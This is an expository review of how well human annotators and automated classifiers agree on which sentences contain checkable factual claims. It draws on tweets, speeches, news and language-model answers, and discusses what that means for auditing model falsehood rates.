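Ni and colleagues say that most disagreements were about whether a sentence was specific enough to verify. One governor said that recent years had been "especially trying for our medical professionals". The experts judged this verifiable, because data exist on workloads and stress. They rejected a warning that "authoritarian and illiberal impulses" were growing at home, since people might interpret those words differently. They also rejected a description of a COVID vaccination plan as an "outrageous breach of our federal law", partly because the speaker cited no law. But "trying" is hardly more precise than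 "illiberal", and a lawyer could check the plan against the law it might have broken.

Ni and colleagues repeated the process on 140 COVID-19 tweets from the 2021 CheckThat! competition, and kappa fell to 0.58. It would be natural to conclude that tweets are harder to label than speeches, but the statistic itself probably explains most of the fall. Percentage agreement can be recovered from kappa by rearranging its formula:

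$$p_o = p_e + \kappa(1 - p_e)$$

In the final labels, 81% of the tweets and 64% of the speech sentences contain a checkable claim. If each expert's labels split in about the same proportions, chance agreement $p_e$ would have been 70% for the tweets and 54% for the speeches. Percentage agreement would then have been about 87% for the tweets and 86% for the speeches, meaning the experts disagreed about equally often on both. The tweet sample is also so small that its kappa could be off by nearly 0.2 in either direction.

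### High agreement on tweets about COVID-19

Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) found much higher agreement on similar tweets. In *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic in Social Media*, they asked seven questions about each tweet, beginning with whether it contained a verifiable factual claim. In a pilot with 504 English and 218 Arabic tweets, Fleiss's kappa for the first question was above 0.9. They called the question objective and said it "proved very easy to annotate".

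Their procedure may explain part of this. Between two and five people independently labelled a batch of 25 to 50 tweets, then met to resolve disagreements. All the authors then met to settle any that remained. When a discussion changed the guidelines for a question, the team went back over all its earlier labels for that question. Alam and colleagues calculated agreement as they went along but don't specify whether the 0.9 figure comes from before or after the discussions. If it comes from after, it shows that a small team can settle its differences, which is much easier than getting strangers to agree independently.

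The definition may also have helped. The dataset that Ni and colleagues criticised for excluding all opinions is a later version of this one. The *Annotation Instructions Tutorial* from a related project at the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), where most of Alam's team worked, makes a similar exclusion explicit by telling annotators not to count a claim that appears only in a subordinate part of a sentence. In its example, a tweet says that the writer's "new favorite thing" is Italian mayors losing their tempers with people who break quarantine. The tutorial classes this as an opinion, although it would class the part about the mayors as a claim if it stood alone.

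Under Ni and colleagues' guideline, that tweet would probably count, as does the sentence in which a governor thanks his wife of 34 years. If mixed sentences are excluded, annotators don't have to decide whether the factual part is specific enough, which makes agreement easier. But any falsehoods in those sentences never reach the verdict step.

Agreement was lower in a larger set of tweets from the same line of work, the 3,040 COVID-19 tweets used in the 2022 CheckThat! competition. *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Majer and Šnajder, 2024) lists a Fleiss's kappa of 0.75 for whether a tweet in this set contained a factual claim. Both sets were tweets on the same topic, so the drop from above 0.9 probably has more to do with the annotators and the procedure, though the guidelines may also have changed.

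The same dataset had a slightly lower kappa, 0.70, for whether a tweet was check-worthy. In the pilot, agreement on whether a professional fact-checker should verify a claim was about 0.8. This is surprising because researchers usually criticise check-worthiness as more subjective than checkability. Alam and colleagues also told annotators to base their answer on how false, interesting and harmful the tweet seemed, and agreement on those three questions was only about 0.4 to 0.5. These figures show little difference in how well people agree on the two labels, so the case for measuring checkability instead of check-worthiness depends on what each label means.

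### Lower agreement on news and parliamentary debates

Majer and Šnajder's table also includes two datasets with much lower agreement. EnvironmentalClaims, taken from environmental articles and reports, has an alpha of 0.47. NewsClaims, taken from news articles about COVID-19, has a "Krippendorff-κ" of 0.405, which is presumably also alpha.

Neither figure measures agreement on checkability. In EnvironmentalClaims, annotators looked for claims relevant to misleading green marketing and had to judge, among other things, whether a sentence was too technical. In NewsClaims, they decided whether a sentence made a claim on one of four topics related to the virus. Both definitions are narrow, like Full Fact's quantities-only version, but agreement was much lower than with that version. Narrowing a definition seems to raise agreement only when the remaining cases are easy to recognise.

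Another CheckThat! task asks whether a sentence in a news article is subjective or objective. Ruggeri, Muti and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Subjectivity*, reported agreement in six languages:

| Language | Annotators | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3 | Fleiss's kappa | 0.55 |
| Arabic | Crowd workers who passed a test | Mean pairwise Cohen's kappa | 0.54 |
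| Italian | Number not given | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.53 |
| English | 7, with 3 for each sentence | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.43 |
| Greek | 6 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.36 |
| Romanian | 2 | Cohen's kappa | 0.30 |

The articles, annotators and statistics differed between languages, so the results can't be used to rank the languages by difficulty. The German data allow a cleaner comparison, because the same three native speakers labelled this test set and the previous year's. Their Fleiss's kappa fell from 0.70 to 0.55. About a third of the sentences were subjective in both years, so a change in chance agreement can't explain the fall, and it is too large to be sampling error. The most likely cause is that the new sentences were harder. An auditor who measures agreement on one batch of text can't assume that the same annotators will agree as much on the next.

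Subjectivity also differs from checkability. One published example, a Bulgarian sentence meaning "I felt stupid when I learned the facts", is labelled objective, though nobody but the speaker could easily check it.

The Ukrainian examples include two opinions attributed to politicians. A vice-chancellor's belief that European regulation is failing at some task is labelled subjective, while Donald Trump's statement that Europe has a big problem with immigration is labelled objective. This may be an inconsistency, but one person labelled all the Ukrainian sentences, so there was no second set of labels to compare against. The Polish sentences also had only one labeller.

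Goldin and colleagues (2025) had three linguists label 100 Hebrew sentences from Israel's parliament as worth checking, not worth checking or not a factual proposition. The agreement figures cover only the 65 sentences that all three linguists had divided into the same claims. For these, the mean kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.58, and each annotator's average agreement with the other two was between 0.50 and 0.63. All three chose the same class in 57% of the 65 sentences, so they agreed on both the claims and the class in only 37 of the original 100. Leaving out disagreements about what the claims are makes a labelling scheme look more reliable than it is.

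### Comparing the studies

The table below estimates percentage agreement, which makes some of these results easier to compare. It uses the rearranged formula for kappa and calculates chance agreement from the share of claims (or of subjective sentences) in the final labels. The estimates are rough because that share may have been different in the annotators' own labels. The Hebrew figure instead comes directly from the published breakdown of the three annotators' choices.

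| Study | Material | Judgement | Kappa or alpha | Percentage agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alam and colleagues | COVID-19 tweets, pilot | Contains a claim | Over 0.9 | Over 95% |
| Konstantinovskiy and colleagues | Political TV | Contains a quantity | 0.70 | 94% |
| Majer and Šnajder | CheckThat! 2022 tweets | Contains a claim | 0.75 | 88% |
| Ni and colleagues | CheckThat! 2021 tweets | Contains a claim | 0.58 | 87% |
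| Konstantinovskiy and colleagues | Political TV | Contains a claim, broader definition | 0.53 | 87% |
| Ni and colleagues | Governors' speeches | Contains a claim | 0.69 | 86% |
| Ruggeri and colleagues | German news, 2024 | Subjective | 0.70 | 87% |
| Ruggeri and colleagues | German news, 2025 | Subjective | 0.55 | 80% |
| Ruggeri and colleagues | English news | Subjective | 0.43 | 77% |
| Goldin and colleagues | Hebrew parliament | Worth checking (three classes) | 0.58 | 71% |

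In the four rows from 88% down to 86%, annotators judged whether a text contained a claim under a fairly broad definition. They disagreed on roughly one text in seven or eight in all four cases, but their kappas and alphas range from 0.53 to 0.75. Much of this spread therefore comes from differences in how common claims were. Under Full Fact's broader definition, only 17% of the television sentences were claims, so chance agreement was high and alpha was low.

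The four tasks may still have differed in difficulty. Political television is full of remarks such as "What do you think?", which almost anyone would label correctly, and Full Fact's volunteers may have disagreed more than Ni's experts on the sentences that needed thought. Training may also make a difference, but its effect is the hardest to separate from the other factors because none of these studies gave the same sentences and the same definition to trained and untrained people.

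### Readers without training

Public surveys give some idea of how well people can tell factual statements from opinions after only a brief explanation. In *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018), the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 5,035 American adults to classify short statements from the news. Five were opinions and five were factual, meaning that evidence could prove or disprove them. Pew told respondents to classify such statements as factual even if they thought them inaccurate.

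Only 26% of participants classified all five factual statements correctly, and 35% classified all five opinions correctly. Guessing would have given about 3% in each case, so most people weren't answering at random. People with high political awareness did better, but only 36% of them got all the factual statements right.

Democrats and Republicans made different mistakes. Among Democrats, 89% recognised "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" as a factual statement, compared with 63% of Republicans. But 37% of Democrats said the opinion that a $15 minimum wage is "essential for the health of the U.S. economy" was a factual statement, compared with 17% of Republicans. People who wrongly called a factual statement an opinion also tended to disagree with it. Many of them seem to have used "opinion" to mean a statement they rejected.

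*Fact-opinion differentiation* (Mettler and Mondak, 2024) used another survey of American adults to separate partisan mistakes from random ones. Nearly half of the respondents did no better than chance. Knowing more about politics made people more accurate, but stronger hostility between the parties made them more likely to see their own side's statements as facts and the other side's as opinions.

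Partisan mistakes can inflate agreement statistics, because annotators who share a bias will agree with each other. If an auditor recruited mostly supporters of one party to label political answers, kappa could be high even though the labels were consistently skewed. Full Fact had a milder form of this problem when it asked volunteers which claims were trivial. Some might call "The NHS is there for everyone" trivial, while others might read it as a claim about people's legal rights. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues dropped the category, partly because such choices can be highly political.

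Pew's statements were also easier to classify than most of what an auditor would face. Pew put two other statements, including one saying that voter fraud had undermined the results of US elections, in a separate "borderline" group and left them out of the scores. The scored statements were short, stood alone and clearly belonged to one class, unlike the mixed and vague sentences that Ni's experts had to debate.

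## Agreement among people labelling model answers

The studies above used speeches, tweets and broadcasts by people. Model answers differ in that they often come as lists, tend to open and close with summaries, and follow facts with remarks about why the facts matter. Few studies have asked people to label this kind of text for checkability. The most complete is the one Metropolitansky and Larson ran to test Claimify.

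### The Claimify annotation study

Metropolitansky and Larson had people label 6,490 sentences from 396 long answers that Copilot wrote from web search results. They split the answers at every line break and then at the end of every sentence. The three annotators were one of the two authors and two members of their research group who knew the field but had not helped build Claimify.

Annotators read each answer with its question and had four options for every sentence. They could tag it as definitely containing a checkable claim, probably containing one or probably not containing one, or leave it untagged if they were confident it contained none. Leaving sentences untagged saved work, but it made a sentence that an annotator overlooked look the same as one that the annotator confidently rejected.

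| Round | Answers | Labels per sentence | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| First practice round | 9 | 3 | 0.44 |
| Second practice round | 9 | 3 | 0.54 |
| Final round | 378 | 2 | 0.72 |

Annotators worked independently in every round. After each practice round, they discussed their disagreements until they resolved them. For the final round, Metropolitansky and Larson divided the answers into three groups of 126 and gave each annotator two groups.

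Both annotators were confident about 82% of the final-round sentences, and alpha for those was 0.86. At least one annotator was unsure about the other 18%. If claims were about as common in both sets, the two alphas imply that annotators disagreed on more than 40% of the unsure set, close to the 50% expected from random labels. An auditor could get very reliable labels by dropping those sentences, but would miss any falsehoods in nearly a fifth of the text.

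In the final round, the author was one of the two annotators for two of the three groups of answers. The author's label was used whenever the two disagreed, so the final labels for all 252 answers in these groups, out of 396 in total, are the author's. The second annotator's labels affected only the agreement statistic. In the third group, the author settled disagreements between the other two annotators.

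The author who labelled the answers probably understood the definition best, and a single judge is likely to be more consistent than several. But these labels were then treated as the correct answers when scoring Claimify, which the same author had helped build around the same guidelines. In close cases, Claimify's output may match the author's label even though other careful readers would reject both. Metropolitansky and Larson acknowledge that more annotators would have made the labels more reliable, but adding people from the same group wouldn't remove this problem.

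### Clearer concept or local convention

The rise in alpha from 0.44 to 0.54 could easily be chance, because nine answers contain only about 150 sentences. The further rise to 0.72 is harder to attribute to chance, but the material also changed between rounds. In the German news data described earlier, the same three annotators' kappa changed by 0.15 from one year's sentences to the next.

If most of the rise in alpha is real, the discussions may have caused it by giving the annotators a clearer idea of what makes a statement specific enough to check, in which case other people who read the guidelines should reach similar labels. But alpha would also rise if the three annotators had learned each other's rulings on awkward cases, which outsiders could not guess.

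Agreement can also rise steeply on qualities much vaguer than checkability. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), a study of how to evaluate summaries of opinions, three raters scored summaries on seven qualities in two rounds, and average alpha rose from 0.50 to 0.80. Agreement rose most on specificity, from 0.34 to 0.76, and least on how well a summary covered the aspects discussed in the reviews, from 0.64 to 0.82. Coverage was one of the qualities that raters could check against the reviews. Agreement started lower and rose more where raters had less to check their scores against, so a rise alone is weak evidence that people have found a clearer concept.

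The most direct test is to have newcomers who have never spoken to the original annotators label the same sentences using only the written guidelines. *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026) comes close to this. It reports that after excluding the annotator who had worked on the guidelines, the other three still reached an alpha of 0.80 on claims. That is encouraging, but the result is based on only 60 sentences, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.92, and the sentences came from scientific papers rather than model answers.

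Training two teams separately on the same guidelines would be a stronger test. If annotators agreed within each team but not across teams, the guidelines would be leaving too much to local convention. It would also help to know which disputes had disappeared. If they had disappeared only for cases with an explicit ruling, such as a sentence that introduces a list, that would suggest annotators had memorised the rulings. Fewer disputes over kinds of sentence that nobody had discussed would be better evidence of a shared concept.

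With the Claimify labels, an easier check would be to calculate alpha separately for the answers that the two non-authors labelled and for those the author helped label. Similar alphas would suggest that the non-authors weren't just learning to predict the author's labels, although all three annotators had taken part in the same discussions. Metropolitansky and Larson give a single figure for the whole final round.

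A convention can still be good enough for an audit if it is written down and others can apply it. If two auditors use different unwritten conventions, both could report high agreement and then publish different falsehood rates for the same model.

### What VeriScore's raters agreed about

Song and colleagues had three raters compare VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's for 15 texts from each of eight sources. All three raters made the same choice for 99 of the 120 texts. The kappa of 0.77 measures their agreement on which list they preferred, not on which sentences were checkable.

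Raters preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 choices, and 19 of those preferences were marginal. But this doesn't show that raters agree on which sentences are opinions, because two people could disagree about a dozen sentences in a text and still both prefer the list with fewer opinions.

The kappa also depends on how the choices are coded. The raters were unanimous on 99 texts and split two to one on 21, so they agreed in 88% of pairwise comparisons. If they saw the lists in random order and their choices were coded only by position, chance agreement would be 50%, which gives a kappa of 0.77. If the choices were instead coded by method, chance agreement would be 87%, because the raters nearly always chose VeriScore, and kappa would be about 0.13.

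Six of the eight sources were human writing, including Wikipedia articles, stories and Reddit posts. Only the biographies and a set of shared ChatGPT conversations contained answers from models.

### Other labelled collections of model output

In *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) had ten annotators sort statements from ChatGPT's answers into factual claims, opinions, non-claims such as questions and commands, and "other", for remarks like "As a language model, I cannot". The annotators, who ranged from master's students to professors, worked in pairs. Partners labelled independently, then discussed their differences, with a third person joining if necessary. They discarded cases that remained unsettled. The final labels therefore don't show how often partners initially disagreed.

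Wang and colleagues' collection would be a poor test of whether people agree on which claims are factual, because 661 of its 678 extracted claims are factual. The researchers looked for answers that were dense with facts and likely to be false. They also removed 16 of the 110 answers they had begun to annotate, including seven that described procedures, six that responded to non-factual questions and one that caused strong disagreement. Claims are hardest to separate from other content in these kinds of answer.

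Correcting for chance would also lower the agreement score sharply here. If two annotators each called 17 of the 678 claims non-factual but agreed on only seven of those, they would have 97% agreement but a kappa of only 0.40.

*WildClaims* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) does report agreement, and its material is closer to everyday use. It extracted claims from 3,000 real conversations with ChatGPT, using VeriScore's method and a simpler prompt. Two of its authors independently judged whether 100 claims from each method were check-worthy, meaning that someone would need to verify them with an outside source. Cohen's kappa was 0.58 for VeriScore's claims and 0.67 for the simpler prompt's. Each annotator's totals imply that they disagreed on 20 and 16 claims respectively. With only 100 claims per method, the difference between the kappas may be noise.

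Some of these disagreements may have been about whether a claim was important rather than whether it could be checked. The annotators also saw only claims the extraction methods had found. VeriScore's method produced 90,797 claims from the conversations and the simpler prompt produced 31,108, so much of the selection had happened before anyone measured agreement.

A larger Japanese collection handles disputes in an unusual way. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, took 1,913 claims from eleven models' answers to questions about misleading information on social media. Three professional annotators decided whether web sources supported or refuted each claim or left it open. They could also mark a claim "unevaluable" for one of four reasons:

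- It used a relative term such as "large" without a figure or a comparison.
- It was a hypothetical.
- It described the model's own position or abilities.
- It expressed a value or a recommendation.

The final label was "unevaluable" only if all three annotators chose it. If two chose it and the third found a source that supported the claim, the final label was "supported". The final share of unevaluable claims, 9.1%, is therefore the lowest these votes could have produced, and every disputed claim stayed in the denominator. Annotators chose "unevaluable" for some claims even though the program that extracted them had already tried to revise each one to make it verifiable.

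Niwa and colleagues had two more people relabel 50 claims to check their labels, and all three sets of labels matched on 94% of the claims. But the new annotators received the passage the original annotators had used. Unevaluable claims have no such passage, so the check is probably weak evidence about agreement on that label.

An auditor who wants to reuse a collection like these also needs to check what its labels mean. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for long research reports written by AI systems, divides claims into six types and verifies only three, which cover claims with a citation and claims whose source appears elsewhere in the report. In one of its examples, the statement that new solar panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane is clearly checkable in the ordinary sense, but it falls outside these three types because the report gives no source for it. Excluding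 such claims makes sense when measuring how well a report uses its sources, but a falsehood rate calculated this way would miss errors in claims that have no source in the report.

### Features of model prose that cause disputes

List items can be hard to label because many have no main verb. One Copilot answer contained the item "The announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi on 28 February 2018." An annotator has to decide whether this asserts anything, and it is also unclear whether Taniguchi announced the project or designed it. After the annotation, Metropolitansky and Larson classed 8% of the sentences as invalid, including fragments, introductions to lists and bare references, and excluded them from their tests of Claimify. The annotators had already labelled these sentences, so part of the measured disagreement may concern text that hardly counts as a statement.

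Models often begin a passage by introducing what follows and end it with a lesson. The Claimify guidelines say that such openings and closings "usually" contain no checkable claim, so annotators have to judge the exceptions themselves. This can conflict with the rule that a mixed sentence counts as checkable if any part of it is factual. One example in the guidelines begins with "Therefore" and concludes that industry events can help new businesses, "as demonstrated by Jane's experience at the Tech Networking Club". The guidelines count it as checkable because it implies that Jane had an experience at the club, but an annotator could reasonably have rejected it as a closing remark.

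Copilot adds comments to the ends of factual sentences. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, John emphasises the support he received from executives, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". If John made the point about mentorship, the phrase attributes an opinion to him, and that attribution can be checked. If the model added the point, it is only the model's interpretation. Both readings are grammatical, and annotators may choose different ones without noticing.

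Generic advice is often worded as a claim about cause and effect. The Claimify guidelines classify "Leveraging AI is essential for maximizing productivity" as an opinion, but an annotator who knows of research on AI and productivity might read it as a causal claim that evidence could contradict. Political speech contains generalities too, but a fact-checker can often ask the speaker what they meant, whereas a model's answer may have no more specific meaning to find.

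Speculation can be hard to tell from a known risk in hedged statements. One answer included the claim that some organisms "may not survive much longer without conservation efforts". Claimify discarded this part of the sentence as speculation, although biologists estimate extinction risks. Annotators with different backgrounds could follow the same instructions and still disagree about whether it is speculation.

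Copilot and similar systems also report on their own searches. The Claimify guidelines exclude statements such as "The search results did not find any indication of X". By contrast, when a model stated that no decision to abolish a Japanese gift tax exemption in 2024 had been announced, Niwa and colleagues counted the statement as supported. A user could take the same message from either statement, although the first describes a search and the second describes the world. Their annotators accepted some negative claims because none of the web pages they had been given mentioned the event. An auditor who excludes reports of failed searches but counts negative claims is relying on a small difference in wording, which a model could change without telling the user anything new.

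The Claimify guidelines don't address requests for a model to write something. In Joko and colleagues' sample, only about a third of requests explicitly sought information, and another third asked for creative writing or editing. One user wanted a fake lawsuit, and ChatGPT's draft cited a "Torture Act" that doesn't exist. Another was writing about English knights visiting Japan in the 14th century, and ChatGPT described a samurai code of honour as though it had existed at the time. Joko and colleagues treat both as factual claims that need checking, but an annotator following VeriScore's rules, which exclude fictional stories, might leave both out. An auditor of a general-purpose chatbot would need a rule for invented material that a reader could mistake for fact.

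## Classifiers built for fact-checkers: ClaimBuster and the CheckThat! tasks

An audit of thousands of answers contains too many sentences for people to label, so a program has to pick out the checkable claims. The programs with the longest track record were built to help fact-checkers find statements worth checking in debates, tweets and news articles. Most of the results below date from before 2025, and today's language models are far more capable than the systems that produced them. The results still matter because they show how a classifier can score well and yet be unsuitable for an audit.

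### How ClaimBuster scored a sentence

Hassan, Arslan and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Automated Fact-Checking*, described the version of ClaimBuster that covered the 2016 US presidential debates. It turned each sentence into a list of numbers, called features. Suppose a candidate says that the country had a budget surplus when President Bush came into office and that the national debt was "a little over five trillion". ClaimBuster used three kinds of feature:

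- **Words.** The program dropped very common words, cut the rest down to their stems, and gave a stem more weight if it was rare in other sentences.
- **Parts of speech.** It counted each grammatical type of word, here including three past-tense verbs ("had", "came" and "was") and two number words.
- **Entities.** It counted the names of people, places, organisations and so on, here one person.

A support vector machine then learned from labelled debate sentences how to use these features. This method treats each sentence as a point in a space with one dimension per feature and looks for the boundary that best separates the classes. To rank sentences, Hassan and colleagues trained it to separate check-worthy sentences from all others. The program scored each new sentence by converting its position relative to the boundary into an estimated probability that it was check-worthy.

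Past-tense verbs and numbers were the most informative features. About 45% of check-worthy sentences contained a number, compared with 6% of non-factual ones. But the words alone contained nearly all of this information, and adding the other two kinds of feature barely changed the results.

Hassan and colleagues also used the support vector machine to sort 8,231 sentences into ClaimBuster's three classes. They split the sentences into four parts and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the other three.

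| Class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Check-worthy factual | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Unimportant factual | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Non-factual | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The program found only a quarter of the unimportant factual sentences. Hassan and colleagues attribute this to the class being the most ambiguous, since it lies between the other two. Their example "Two days ago we ate lunch at a restaurant" has a past-tense verb and a number, like many check-worthy claims. It is unimportant only because the public wouldn't care, and none of the features measures that. The class is also small, so a program loses little overall accuracy by ignoring it. Of the two other methods they tried, one found no unimportant sentences and the other found fewer than 1% of them. More data probably wouldn't have helped much, since the support vector machine did about as well with 4,000 sentences as with 20,000.

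An auditor wouldn't mind if the program confused important facts with unimportant ones, because both are checkable. The harmful mistakes are those between factual and non-factual sentences. Hassan and colleagues don't report precision and recall for that distinction, but it is possible to estimate them. Their averages across the classes imply that about 71% of the test sentences were non-factual. Out of 1,000 sentences, that gives 710 non-factual and 290 factual ones:

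- With a recall of 0.925, the program correctly labels 657 of the 710 as non-factual.
- Its precision for that class is 0.873, so it must give the label to about 752 sentences in total. About 95 of these are really factual.
- It therefore finds 195 of the 290 factual sentences, a recall of 67%.
- It labels 248 sentences as factual, and 195 of them really are, a precision of 79%.

The program would have filtered out a third of the factual sentences before the verdict step, even on the kind of text it was trained on.

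### Objective tone is not the same as factual content

Programs that detect opinions already existed when Hassan and colleagues built ClaimBuster, and they tested whether one of these could filter out the non-factual sentences. They ran two subjectivity classifiers from a software package called OpinionFinder on ClaimBuster's 1,032 expert-labelled screening sentences. One was a trained model that called every sentence either subjective or objective:

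| Experts' label | Called subjective | Called objective |
|---|---|---|
| Non-factual | 157 | 574 |
| Unimportant factual | 5 | 58 |
| Check-worthy factual | 44 | 194 |

It labeled 574 of the 731 non-factual sentences objective. If an auditor had kept only the "objective" sentences, 252 of the remaining 826 (31%) would have been factual, compared with 29% before filtering. The filter therefore did hardly better than picking sentences at random, and it would also have removed 44 of the 238 check-worthy claims.

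The other classifier used hand-written rules and labeled a sentence "unknown" when its confidence was low. It labeled only 25 sentences subjective. Of the 782 it labeled objective, 535 were non-factual.

Part of the failure may come from applying a classifier to a different kind of text than it was trained on. But objectivity is also a different property from checkability. It is mainly a matter of tone and viewpoint, while checkability depends on whether evidence could settle what the sentence asserts. "You remember the last time you said that?" is one of ClaimBuster's examples of a non-factual sentence, yet it expresses no opinion. A speaker can also state a precise, checkable figure in an angry sentence. The difference matters for model answers because language models tend to write in a neutral tone whether or not they are saying anything specific.

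### Why a good ranking is not enough for an audit

ClaimBuster ranked sentences by check-worthiness much better than it classified them. All of its 25 highest-scoring debate sentences were check-worthy, as were 94% of the top 100 and 68% of the top 500.

Ranking claims by score suits a fact-checker, who has time for only the top few. An auditor needs a yes or no for every sentence, including the many with inconclusive scores in the middle. That requires a cut-off score, and even a good ranking doesn't show where to set it.

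The obvious cut-off of 0.5 would probably have excluded many claims that professional fact-checkers wanted to check. In the 21 primary debates before the 2016 election, only 5% of the Republican candidates' sentences and 7% of the Democratic candidates' scored above it, although 24% of sentences in the labelled debates were check-worthy. The primaries may have contained fewer check-worthy claims, but even the sentences that CNN chose to fact-check had an average score of only 0.43, against 0.26 for the rest.

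Hassan and colleagues also tried the ranking on 1,000 random political tweets, of which only 39 were check-worthy.

| Highest-scoring tweets | Check-worthy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 50 | 15 | 30% |
| 100 | 19 | 19% |
| 200 | 29 | 15% |
| 500 | 35 | 7% |

They call these results weaker but still satisfactory. The results would be poor for an audit, since finding 35 of the 39 claims means wrongly accepting 465 other tweets.

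Much of the drop in precision comes from the tweets' low base rate, meaning that few of them (39 of 1,000) were check-worthy. On debates, the program found 67% of check-worthy sentences and wrongly selected about 8% of the others. If it had done as well on the tweets, it would have selected 26 of the 39 check-worthy ones and about 76 of the other 961, and its precision would still have fallen from 72% to about 26%. In fact, only 19 of its top 100 tweets were check-worthy, so the program also seems to have been somewhat worse at identifying check-worthy tweets.

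### Check-worthiness at CheckThat!

The CheckThat! competitions have run every year since 2018 as part of CLEF, a conference on evaluating language technology. The organisers release labelled training data, and teams submit predictions for a test set whose labels they haven't seen. According to the *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab* (2024), check-worthiness was the only task to appear in every edition up to that year. The 2018 and 2019 editions used political debates and speeches in Arabic and English, and the organisers added tweets in 2020 and more languages in 2021.

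From 2022 the main measure of check-worthiness systems was F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ for the check-worthy class:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A system needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. In 2022 the teams worked only with tweets, mostly about COVID-19 and politics. *Overview of the CLEF-2022 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Identifying Relevant Claims* (Nakov, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2022) reports best F1 scores of 0.80 for Turkish, 0.70 for English, 0.64 for Dutch, 0.63 for Arabic, 0.62 for Bulgarian and 0.57 for Spanish. Professional fact-checkers had labelled the Spanish tweets, and Nakov and colleagues leave open whether that explains the low score.

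The next two years' results are in *Overview of the CLEF-2023 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Check-Worthiness* (Alam, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2023) and *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Check-Worthiness Estimation* (Hasanain, Suwaileh and colleagues, 2024). The table adds the F1 that a program would get by labelling every item check-worthy, calculated from the number of items in each class.

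| Year | Test material | Check-worthy | F1 from selecting everything | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | English debates | 34% | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 2023 | Arabic tweets | 75% | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 2023 | Spanish tweets | 10% | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 2024 | English debates | 26% | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| 2024 | Dutch tweets | 40% | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 2024 | Arabic tweets | 36% | 0.53 | 0.57 |

The best Arabic system of 2023 had an F1 of 0.81, lower than a program would have scored by selecting every tweet. The best Spanish system did far better against that baseline, although its F1 was only 0.64. F1 is not very informative when most items belong to the class being detected, as is usual in model answers. In the Copilot data, where 63% of sentences contained a checkable claim, selecting every sentence would give an F1 of 0.77.

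English debates produced the highest scores, probably because the teams could train on more than 20,000 sentences, mostly ClaimBuster's, and were tested on new sentences of the same kind. The fall from 0.90 to 0.80 doesn't show that systems got worse, because both test sets were small, with 108 and 88 check-worthy sentences, and check-worthy ones were rarer in 2024.

### From trained encoders to language models

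In 2022 most teams used encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, which are neural networks that represent each word based on the words around it. ClaimBuster's word weights couldn't take this context into account. Researchers fine-tune these encoders by training them further on labelled examples of the task.

Larger language models took over some of the top places, but by small margins. The 2023 winners on English debates fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 and found that an encoder, DeBERTaV3, did almost exactly as well. In 2024 the English winners fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 and scored 0.802, against 0.796 for a team using DeBERTa. The 2024 winners could also discard 44% of their training data with almost no loss, another sign that the number of labels wasn't limiting performance.

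Some teams skipped training and gave a language model instructions and examples. One of them won the Dutch task in 2024 by 0.002, after running out of time to add a trained classifier. Another team gave Google's Gemini 600 labelled sentences and asked it to answer "true" or "false" without explaining what the labels meant. The team came 25th out of 26 in English, with an F1 of 0.49. The examples alone were evidently not enough to convey the definition of check-worthiness.

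### The subjectivity task and its 2025 results

In 2023 the organisers added a task on subjectivity in news articles. Systems had to decide whether a sentence expresses its author's own view or presents its topic objectively. The organisers scored them by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for subjective and objective sentences, so a system couldn't do well by giving every sentence the same label.

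*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 2 on Subjectivity* (Struß, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2024) reports that no team beat the organisers' simple baseline of 0.75 for Bulgarian, and that the best Arabic score was only 0.50. The 2025 task dropped the Bulgarian test and added four languages for which the teams got no training data. The table compares the best scores from 2024 with those that Ruggeri and colleagues published for 2025, and again includes the score for a program that always gives the same answer.

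| Language | Training data | Best in 2024 | Best in 2025 | Calling everything objective, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Yes | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Romanian | No | – | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Italian | Yes | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| English | Yes | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Polish | No | – | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Arabic | Yes | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Ukrainian | No | – | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Greek | No | – | 0.51 | 0.45 |

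Every team did poorly on Greek, and only five of the 13 teams clearly beat the score for labeling everything objective. In Ukrainian, the winners scored 0.64, barely ahead of the 0.63 scored by the baseline, a small multilingual encoder with a simple classifier on top. Arabic was difficult too. One team reached 0.69 by combining encoders with language models, but no other team scored above 0.60.

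A lack of training data doesn't explain this pattern. The teams had more training sentences for Arabic than for any other language, and none for Romanian, where the best system scored 0.81. Disagreement between annotators doesn't seem to explain it either, at first sight, because the Romanian annotators had the lowest agreement (kappa 0.30).

The Romanian score of 0.81 probably measures performance only on sentences that were easy enough for two people to agree about. Ruggeri and colleagues say that two people labelled 300 Romanian sentences, but the test set contains only 206, and they don't explain what happened to the other 94. If those were the sentences on which the two people disagreed, kappa would have been about 0.29, almost exactly the published figure, so the organisers probably removed every disputed sentence. The Greek test set kept 284 of its 300 sentences, so most of its hard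 cases probably stayed in.

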